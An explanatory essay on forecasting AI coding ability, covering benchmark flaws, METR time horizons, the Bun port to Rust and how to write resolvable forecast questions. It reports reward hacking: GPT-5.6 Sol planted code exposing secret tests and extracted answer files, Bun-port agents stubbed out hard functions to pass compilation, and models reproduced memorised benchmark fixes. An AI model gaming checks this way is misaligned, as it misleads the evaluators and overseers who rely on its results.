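By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for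 extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%. To reach 90%, it would also have to pass at least 32 tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible as written.

A model can pass such tasks if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. A score above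 90% might therefore be better evidence of memorization than of programming skill.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest don't run reliably on its computers. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness and retested important models, and their scores rose significantly. A forecast about these scores could have come true that month without any improvement in the models.

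#### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder and more varied test, built from code that models had not seen. At first, the models that led on Verified scored considerably lower on Pro. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

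The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound on these counts. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests hardly check the requested feature, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

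### When a benchmark loses its credibility

Suppose that in January 2026 a site opened a question on whether any model would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. A month later, OpenAI published its first audit. The site could cancel the question, move it to a better benchmark or leave it unchanged.

Switching to another benchmark would have been a mistake. The obvious replacement was SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended and then rejected within months. The same percentage also represents a different level of ability on a harder test.

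Leaving the question unchanged is usually the fairest choice as long as someone still publishes scores that meet its written rules. People made their forecasts on that wording, and some may have already accounted for the faulty tests. But forecasters' scores then depend partly on how well they knew the benchmark's defects, and a "yes" would not be good evidence that AI can fix nine bugs in ten.

Cancelling a question makes more sense when nobody reports the score any more. If the other companies had followed OpenAI and stopped publishing results, a question that counted only company announcements would have become more likely to resolve "no", regardless of what the models could do. A question that named Epoch AI as its source could still have resolved, because Epoch kept running the test after marking it "Flawed".

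### What maintainers would accept

Code that passes fair tests may still not satisfy a project's maintainers. In a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes.

The AI work came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, maintainers saw only work that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted everything else as a failure. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a pull request, although they may sometimes have guessed.

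Maintainers' reviews can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR expressed every result as a share of that human baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Roughly half of the AI work that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some of it for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, and some because it broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue. The result was similar when METR counted as accepted any pull request that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

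The comparison puts AI at an important disadvantage because each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. However, maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests with a change, which favored the agents.

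OpenAI found tests that reject good work, while METR found that maintainers would often refuse work that passes. When METR's maintainers looked at a few pull requests that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. METR's sample was small and non-random, and OpenAI had deliberately audited tasks that a model kept failing. For the models METR studied, the more common error on an ordinary task was probably a pass that a maintainer would refuse, though newer models may do better.

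### How a time horizon is fitted

A percentage score stops being useful as it approaches 100%. Time horizons avoid this in principle, because there is always a longer task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them.

METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. It then has the AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

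p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 0.5), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h / 4^(1/β). For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.8 hours if β is 0.8 and 1.6 hours if β is 0.6.

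Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on a technology blog, lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

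Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so the choice of success rate can change which model is ahead, though these figures are uncertain enough that the order could be wrong at either rate. The choice also affects when a question resolves. A question about an eight-hour horizon would have resolved yes in February 2026 at 50%, but no model in the table reaches eight hours at 80%. If horizons double every four months and the 50% horizon is 5.6 times the 80% horizon, models reach a given threshold about ten months later at 80% than at 50%.

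A 50% horizon of two hours is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the people it timed were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who knew the project would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a working day for an experienced employee.

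#### The limits of the tasks

According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, which is why METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of the early version of Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. METR expanded its task set in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated by the end of February.

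Published values can also change. When METR (2026) introduced the larger set, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. A question about whether that model had a horizon of at least 14 hours would have resolved yes in February and no in April.

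#### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

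| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first row follows METR's standard method, but METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so the second interval extends to more than five working years. METR instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

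Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the question is how often the AI did what the task asked, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. A question about a 24-hour horizon would have resolved as false under the standard rule and true under either alternative. The problem also affects other models. Metavert reports METR's finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

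#### The November update

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

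A forecaster who used "METR's time horizon" as a resolution criterion in early 2026 now has to decide whether the new tasks count. The old tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models, but if the question resolves on whatever METR currently publishes, METR's choice of tasks can change the outcome.

### Tasks that are easy to check

In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt explains why AI can complete some enormous programming jobs but fail at modest ones. He attributes the difference mainly to whether the AI can easily check its own work. If it can, it writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails, and repeats this for as long as the budget allows. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it.

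When a task is easy to check, a company can train a model on it by rewarding correct results, and the finished model can use the same kind of check while it works. Greenblatt distinguishes such tasks from those that the company can score during training but the AI can't readily check for itself. He thinks performance drops sharply from the first kind to the second, and less from the second to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

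He estimated that AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked tasks needing few new ideas as on METR's tasks, and thought it could plausibly be more than 100 times as long. He thought it was a third to a half as long on tasks picked at random inside an AI company as on METR's. For a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, these estimates imply a horizon of about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the randomly picked ones. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but a forecast of "month-long programming tasks" could be years too early or already out of date, depending on which kind of task it covers.

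Greenblatt also tried using AI for some large jobs. On two that might take a person between 3 and 30 years, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after he spent an hour or two writing guidance. The code quality was low, and the agents tended to stop before making difficult improvements. They did much worse on an AI research problem that was equally easy to check but needed good ideas. On that problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

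#### The port of Bun to Rust

The clearest public example of an easily checked job is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude did it in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

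Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. At first none of the code worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The copies also replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders to get code to compile, until Sumner changed their instructions.

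Bun's test suite makes more than a million individual checks and was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust, so the same tests could be used to check the new version. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed a year to do it.

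Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own installation of Claude Code and found a version number for Bun newer than any public release. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had put the port into a product used by many people. It doesn't test the estimate of the human time by Sumner, whose employer sells the model.

The port is strong evidence that a job's size alone no longer prevents AI from doing it, but much weaker evidence that AI can do most programming. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and people had spent years writing the tests. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and corrected their process when it went wrong. He has since found 19 faults that the port introduced, all now fixed. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, and the tests had missed them.

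The port could still greatly change a count of programming work. Suppose a company has 20 programmers who each work 2,000 hours a year. If AI did a port that would take one person three years, it would account for 6,000 of 46,000 total hours, or 13%, without doing any of the programmers' existing work. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, so a forecaster who counts only tasks that programmers were already doing would exclude it.

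### Trends and levels

The best defence of benchmarks is that they can accurately measure how fast AI is improving even when they mismeasure how good it is. If a benchmark makes every model's time horizon seven times too long, the doubling time stays the same because the error cancels when forecasters compare one model with the next. They can then correct the forecast date by adding the time a sevenfold increase takes. That is about 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months if each doubling takes four months.

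In the maintainers' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when automated tests judged its work and about eight minutes when maintainers did, which METR calls roughly a sevenfold overstatement. For forecasting when AI will reach the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo requires of an Automated Coder, an 11-month correction matters less than uncertainty about the trend.

There is some evidence that the trend is solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis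 did not test whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting about 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth came from passing through this easy range, and forecasters who extend the whole trend are assuming that AI will get through the harder ranges just as quickly.

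The defence also fails if the error grows. OpenAI concluded, for example, that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training. Comparing one year's score with the next doesn't remove that error. In the maintainers' study, the automated horizon was about twice the maintainers' horizon for the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly 20 times for GPT-5. METR considers those estimates far too noisy to establish a trend, but they don't support a constant ratio between the two horizons either.

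Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Earlier that year, Greenblatt thought the gap for ordinary company tasks was not growing rapidly. Naam's evidence is newer and comes from actual work, but four months at one company is a short period, and his analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic.

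If benchmark horizons double every four months and real-work horizons every eight, the gap between them doubles every eight months. A sevenfold gap would grow to 56-fold in two years. The benchmark trend would still predict METR's next measurement well, but no fixed correction would turn it into a date for AI that does most programming.

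## Writing a programming forecast that can be resolved

In a forecasting question about programming, criteria that stay faithful to the idea behind the question usually leave room to argue about whether an event meets them. Precise criteria are easy to apply but may miss that idea.

### Two prediction markets

The stronger Metaculus question about AGI has precise conditions, but a system that can't learn a new job might still meet them.

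The creator of the Manifold market on whether the Metaculus question is too weak plans to wait for that question to resolve and then look at the AI responsible. The answer will be "no" if the creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI, and "yes" if that seems absurd. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether a fundamental limitation stops the AI from doing things like running a company or developing medicines, or whether it only lacks resources such as computing power. If still unsure, the creator will probably poll a couple of AI safety researchers they like and use the average.

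These rules are much closer to what people mean by AGI, but traders have to predict how the market's creator will feel. The market technically passes the clairvoyance test, because the creator's decision will be a recorded fact. But two traders who agreed about everything the AI could do might still disagree about how the market would resolve.

The second market's criteria are too strict. *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, a Manifold market from April 2025, is about coding ability by January 2027. Under the original rules, it resolves "yes" on 1 February 2027 only if nobody can demonstrate an economically valuable coding task that a person can do and AI can't. One problem on a legitimate benchmark is enough for a "no" if a person can solve it and AI can't.

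AI could program better than anyone alive and still fail at one unusual task. Suppose there are 200 kinds of coding task and AI has a 99% chance of mastering each by the deadline. If the outcomes are independent, AI has about a 13% chance of mastering all 200.

The creator soon changed the test, after a trader argued that superhuman coding involves more than doing well at individual tasks. The question now resolves "yes" only if an AI agent can replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems. This changed the question for people who had already bet on it. The trader thought the decision was right but not what the original criteria had implied.

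The new rules also exempt technical work specific to AI research. AI 2027 defines its superhuman coder by that kind of work, so the scenario's main coding milestone could be reached and the market could still resolve "no".

Market prices can mislead too. One trader bet on "no" with the comment "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." Someone who expects money to be worthless after a "yes" has a reason to bet on "no" at almost any odds.

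### Repairing a vague forecast

Suppose someone predicts that AI will soon handle open-source bug reports by itself. They might first write the question "By the end of 2028, will AI be able to resolve half of the open issues on popular open-source projects?"

Second Thoughts found a serious flaw in a similar milestone. Suppose a project receives 100 issues a month. AI resolves 80 immediately, and people resolve another ten. AI couldn't resolve any of the ten that remain open, so its score on open issues is 0%.

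A second attempt could use the share of *closed* issues that AI resolved without help, which in this example is 80 of 90, or 89%. Second Thoughts credits this idea to David Glazer, who commented on the post. This measure avoids the first problem, but it captures the combined effect of all the tools people use and can't assess a particular AI system. Thousands of corrected typos could also raise the figure. Second Thoughts calls this a degenerate solution and gives the example of a book produced by a simple program in 1984, which met the milestone of AI-written fiction only because the milestone didn't require the book to be good.

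A third attempt sets the sample before AI can change it. An organiser picks 300 at random from all the issues users file in March 2028, and copies each project's code as it stood when the issue arrived. AI then works on the copies, and maintainers decide whether they would merge the results. Issues count in proportion to the hours they would take a skilled person, so fixing a typo counts for very little. Jobs that are long only because they repeat a trivial step, such as correcting every spelling mistake in a large codebase, don't count.

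The question is now "Will maintainers accept AI's work on issues representing at least half of the hours in this sample?" It takes a paragraph of rules to explain, and it still leaves out part of the original idea, because maintainers also decide which bug reports deserve attention.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's best-known forecast needs similar work. In March 2025 the company said it expected that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that they could do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone on tasks for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

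Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, restates this as three things that AI would be able to do:

- Carry out virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- Do virtually all the remote work of scientific research at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields, though not at all of them at once.
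- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This leaves the result unclear if AI can automate its own research by then but not most office jobs. He treats the first ability as the minimum and expects employees of AI companies to find it fairly easy to judge.

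Anthropic also didn't give a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in its formal submission to the US government the company wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed 50% and put his own estimate at about 6%. His estimate will score about 0.9 bits better than a 50% forecast if the prediction fails, and about 3.1 bits worse if it comes true.

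#### Predictions that fall due sooner

Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act on the answer, so Greenblatt worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before then. He took the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its timeline to about 60% of its original length, and placed powerful AI in March 2027. The intermediate steps are his reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed them.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
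|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months |
| December 2026 | Much larger | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Much larger | Virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt's own forecast was three to four times slower. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row.

The first row came true approximately on time. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, Greenblatt estimated with low confidence that AI was speeding up research engineering at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.75. For task length, he had suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to allow for the messier work inside an AI company. Halving METR's estimate of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gives 8.7 hours, or about a working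 day. Progress was therefore well ahead of his forecast by the spring.

The June row is harder to judge. A two-week task is 80 hours of work, which corresponds to 160 hours on METR's scale, far beyond what its tasks could reliably measure. Kwa estimated the speedup for Anthropic's researchers at around 2.5 between April and June, while his colleague Nate Rush thought it could be nearer 1.6. Most of that range is well short of "almost 3".

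For September, the best evidence is METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. A fuller version of the Greenblatt formula that Kwa used can convert this figure into a speed-up of the company's staff. It assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest:

progress = ⅔ × (staff speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓

If, as Lifland and colleagues assumed, AI's own contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast, the staff speed-up was about 3.7. METR's range of plausible values would put it between about 1.7 and 8. The September prediction of 5 falls inside that range, but so do the March and June predictions.

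The part of the September row about independent work looks less likely to have come true. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That also makes the December row unlikely. However, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

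Greenblatt had also said in advance that if the June row came true, he would raise his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. Committing to updates like this makes even a prediction that can't yet resolve more useful, because readers can see whether the forecaster follows through.

#### What Anthropic has said since

Amodei has since allowed more time. According to Hagens's summary in *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), Amodei suggested in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI was moderately plausible within one to two years and highly plausible within three. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued "for only a year or two longer". That implies mid-2027 to mid-2028, and Greenblatt would judge the original forecast around the start of that period.

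Neither statement is a clear retraction. The June one is also conditional, so it would go untested if the trends slowed. Someone who scores Anthropic in July 2027 should use the March 2025 wording, since later versions were written with more evidence.

### Ways to settle a question

Once a question has clear terms, someone still has to produce the answer.

| Method | Cost | Main ways it can go wrong |
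|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Low once the test exists | Models may have seen the answers, and companies may train for the test |
| Company disclosure | Low for the forecaster | The company chooses the definition and what to publish |
| Panel of judges | Days or weeks of experts' time | Whoever picks the judges can influence the verdict |
| Field trial on randomly sampled work | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Volunteers may be untypical and may hold back some tasks |
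| Hiring and layoffs | Low, using public statistics | Many things besides AI affect employment |

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a test that is hard today may be useless for a question about 2029. They recommend keeping some tasks secret and adding new ones regularly. A question could name the organisation that will run such a test, but forecasters would then partly be predicting how hard its future tasks will be.

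#### Company disclosure

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the trouble with relying on companies. The company treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was also just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

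METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 2 would have depended on which document the administrator read. The choice of document would have mattered much less for a question about the number, because 1.97 is so close to 2.

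Staff surveys add further uncertainty. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. By November, METR's informal polls found that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a figure few people would take literally.

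Employees may not even be answering the same question. Greenblatt lists four things that "uplift" could mean:

- How much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be equally useful.
- How many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI.
- How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- What share of the work AI does.

Extra people help less than extra speed, so the second measure tends to give a larger number than the first. Redwood Research recommends that an outside group conduct the surveys and focus on employees who understand the definitions and have thought about forecasting. The sample would not be representative, but the answers would be more careful. That seems a good trade for estimating speed-up, although the people most interested in AI forecasting may also be the most enthusiastic about AI.

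#### Judges and trials

A panel of judges can recognise good work that an automated test would reject, but it can also be too strict, as METR's maintainers were with some human-written changes. Question writers can reduce this risk by naming the judges in advance, hiding whether a person or an AI did the work, and including some human work to see how strict the judges are.

A field trial on randomly sampled work comes closest to testing what most people mean by "AI can do programming". Trials of speed-up have had trouble because developers must do some tasks without AI. A trial of what AI can do alone avoids this problem, because the organiser only needs copies of the tasks and developers can keep using whatever tools they like. Companies could still bias the results by leaving out difficult work, or by writing unusually careful instructions once they know an AI will receive them.

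#### Employment

Hiring figures are public, but they depend on demand for software as well as AI's ability. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the programming that employers needed in 2026, and cheaper software triples demand. If the work left to people grows in proportion, employers will need 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times as many programmers as in 2026. A question that tested for falling employment would resolve "no" even though AI was doing most of the programming.

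Conversely, a company that lays off programmers because it is short of money may attribute the layoffs to AI, which sounds better to investors. Job descriptions will also change, as Second Thoughts points out, so "programmer" in the 2030 statistics may not mean what it meant in 2026.

### Three draft questions

The following drafts cover coding assistance, most programming and the replacement of programmers. Their numbers are illustrative, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others.

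#### Assistance

*Will AI make experienced developers at least twice as fast in a randomized trial in the first half of 2028?*

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 tasks of one to eight estimated hours, drawn at random from planned work on projects that the developers know well |
| Unit | Developers' working time without AI divided by their working time with it, including time spent on instructions, checking and corrections |
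| Threshold | A central estimate of at least 2.0 |
| Success rate | Every task counts, and an unfinished task counts as 16 hours |
| Human help | Unlimited, but no generative AI in the comparison group |
| Cost limit | $100 of AI use per task |
| Judge | Two project maintainers who don't know whether the developer used AI |
| Date | Work done from January to June 2028, with results by 31 December |
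| If data are missing | Cancel the question if no trial registered before 2028 meets these terms, or if developers skip more than 10% of their tasks |

If several trials qualify, the first to publish decides the answer.

The question mostly passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant could report the trial's central estimate. The main ambiguity is "working time", because a developer may read email while an agent runs or think about the problem over lunch. The trial's organiser would need a written rule for both cases. Random error also matters. If times vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, a result of 2.0 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.3, so a narrow "yes" would be weak evidence that the true value is above the threshold.

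The draft also leaves out long projects and developers who refuse to work without AI however much they are paid. Those who do take part may be out of practice at coding by hand, which would make AI look more helpful.

#### Most programming

*Will AI working alone complete more than half of a random sample of professional programming work from March 2028, measured in hours?*

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
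| Tasks | 200 tasks from 20 companies, covering the design, writing, testing, debugging and review of software |
| Unit | Hours that each task would take a skilled person without AI, as two engineers estimate before the trial |
| Threshold | More than 50% of the hours |
| Success rate | One attempt at each task, so the result is an average across tasks |
| Human help | Up to five factual questions to the person who requested the work, and one round of review comments |
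| Cost limit | $30 of computing per estimated hour |
| Judge | Two engineers who normally review such work, with a third if they disagree |
| Date | Tasks begun in March 2028 and AI systems on public sale that month, with results by 31 December |
| If data are missing | Use public open-source projects if fewer than ten companies take part, and cancel the question if nobody completes either version |

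The organiser would draw tasks with a probability proportional to their estimated hours, so a 40-hour task would be 40 times as likely to be drawn as a one-hour task. The share of sampled tasks that AI completes would estimate its share of the hours. With 200 tasks and a result near 50%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

The cost limit is slightly above the price of the Bun port, which was $27.50 for each hour Sumner thought his engineers would have needed. The open-source fallback changes the population, but forecasters would know about it from the start and could allow for it.

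A clairvoyant would know every verdict and could calculate the answer, but two terms remain unclear. Companies divide work into tasks differently, and a person could include advice in an answer to a factual question. "Working alone" also overstates the AI's independence, since it gets review comments, but human programmers get those too. A "yes" would not mean that companies could stop checking the AI's work, because the AI might fail unpredictably at the remaining tasks.

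#### Replacement

*By the end of 2030, will at least three established companies have operated for a year with almost no programmers?*

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All programming at companies that had at least 50 programmers, including contractors, on 1 January 2027 |
| Unit | Companies |
| Threshold | Three companies under separate ownership, each with no more than 5% of its earlier number of programmers for 12 months and no fall in revenue |
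| Success rate | Each company's product meets its published availability promise in at least 11 of the 12 months |
| Human help | Other staff may set goals and test the product but may not read or change its code |
| Cost limit | AI and the remaining programmers together cost no more than the company's programmers did in 2026 |
| Judge | An accounting firm with access to staff and contractor records |
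| Date | The 12 months end by 31 December 2030, with a verdict by 30 June 2031 |
| If data are missing | A company that refuses the audit doesn't count, and fewer than three confirmed cases means "no" |

This draft relies on events because companies have little reason to run removal tests. It therefore measures use as well as capability, and AI could become able to replace programmers years before three companies let it. Three cases are better evidence than one, which might be a fluke.

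Before the first audit, the auditor would need rules for whether a manager who edits a settings file is changing the code, and whether an engineer at the AI supplier who fixes a problem for one customer counts as that customer's contractor. A clairvoyant's list of everyone who opened a file of code would not settle either question. A company with an old, stable product could also earn the same revenue for a year while hardly changing the software. Requiring new features would help, but someone would then have to judge which features matter.

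### Cost and access

One objection is that nobody will pay to resolve questions like these. At METR's old rate of $150 an hour, paying developers for the assistance trial would cost about $180,000 if tasks averaged three hours. The trial testing whether AI can do most programming would cost more. If the companies' work resembled the invented firm's, the average sampled task would take about 50 hours, because longer tasks are more likely to be sampled. Computing could then cost up to $300,000, and reviewing would add around $90,000 at three hours per task.

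These sums are large for a forecasting website but small for governments or AI companies. Metaculus's limit of about 15 minutes needn't be an obstacle either, because the administrator would only have to read the published result. Forecasters could also run one expensive trial a year and use it to correct cheaper measures such as time horizons.

The objection holds for most ordinary questions. A forecaster who only wants to know whether coding tools are improving can use a benchmark and accept its faults. The expensive versions make sense when someone will base a major decision on the answer.

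The other objection is that AI companies hold the most important evidence. METR did study one company, Anthropic, from the inside, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work, which is not much for such an important question.

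METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also had a large financial interest in what investors learned. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

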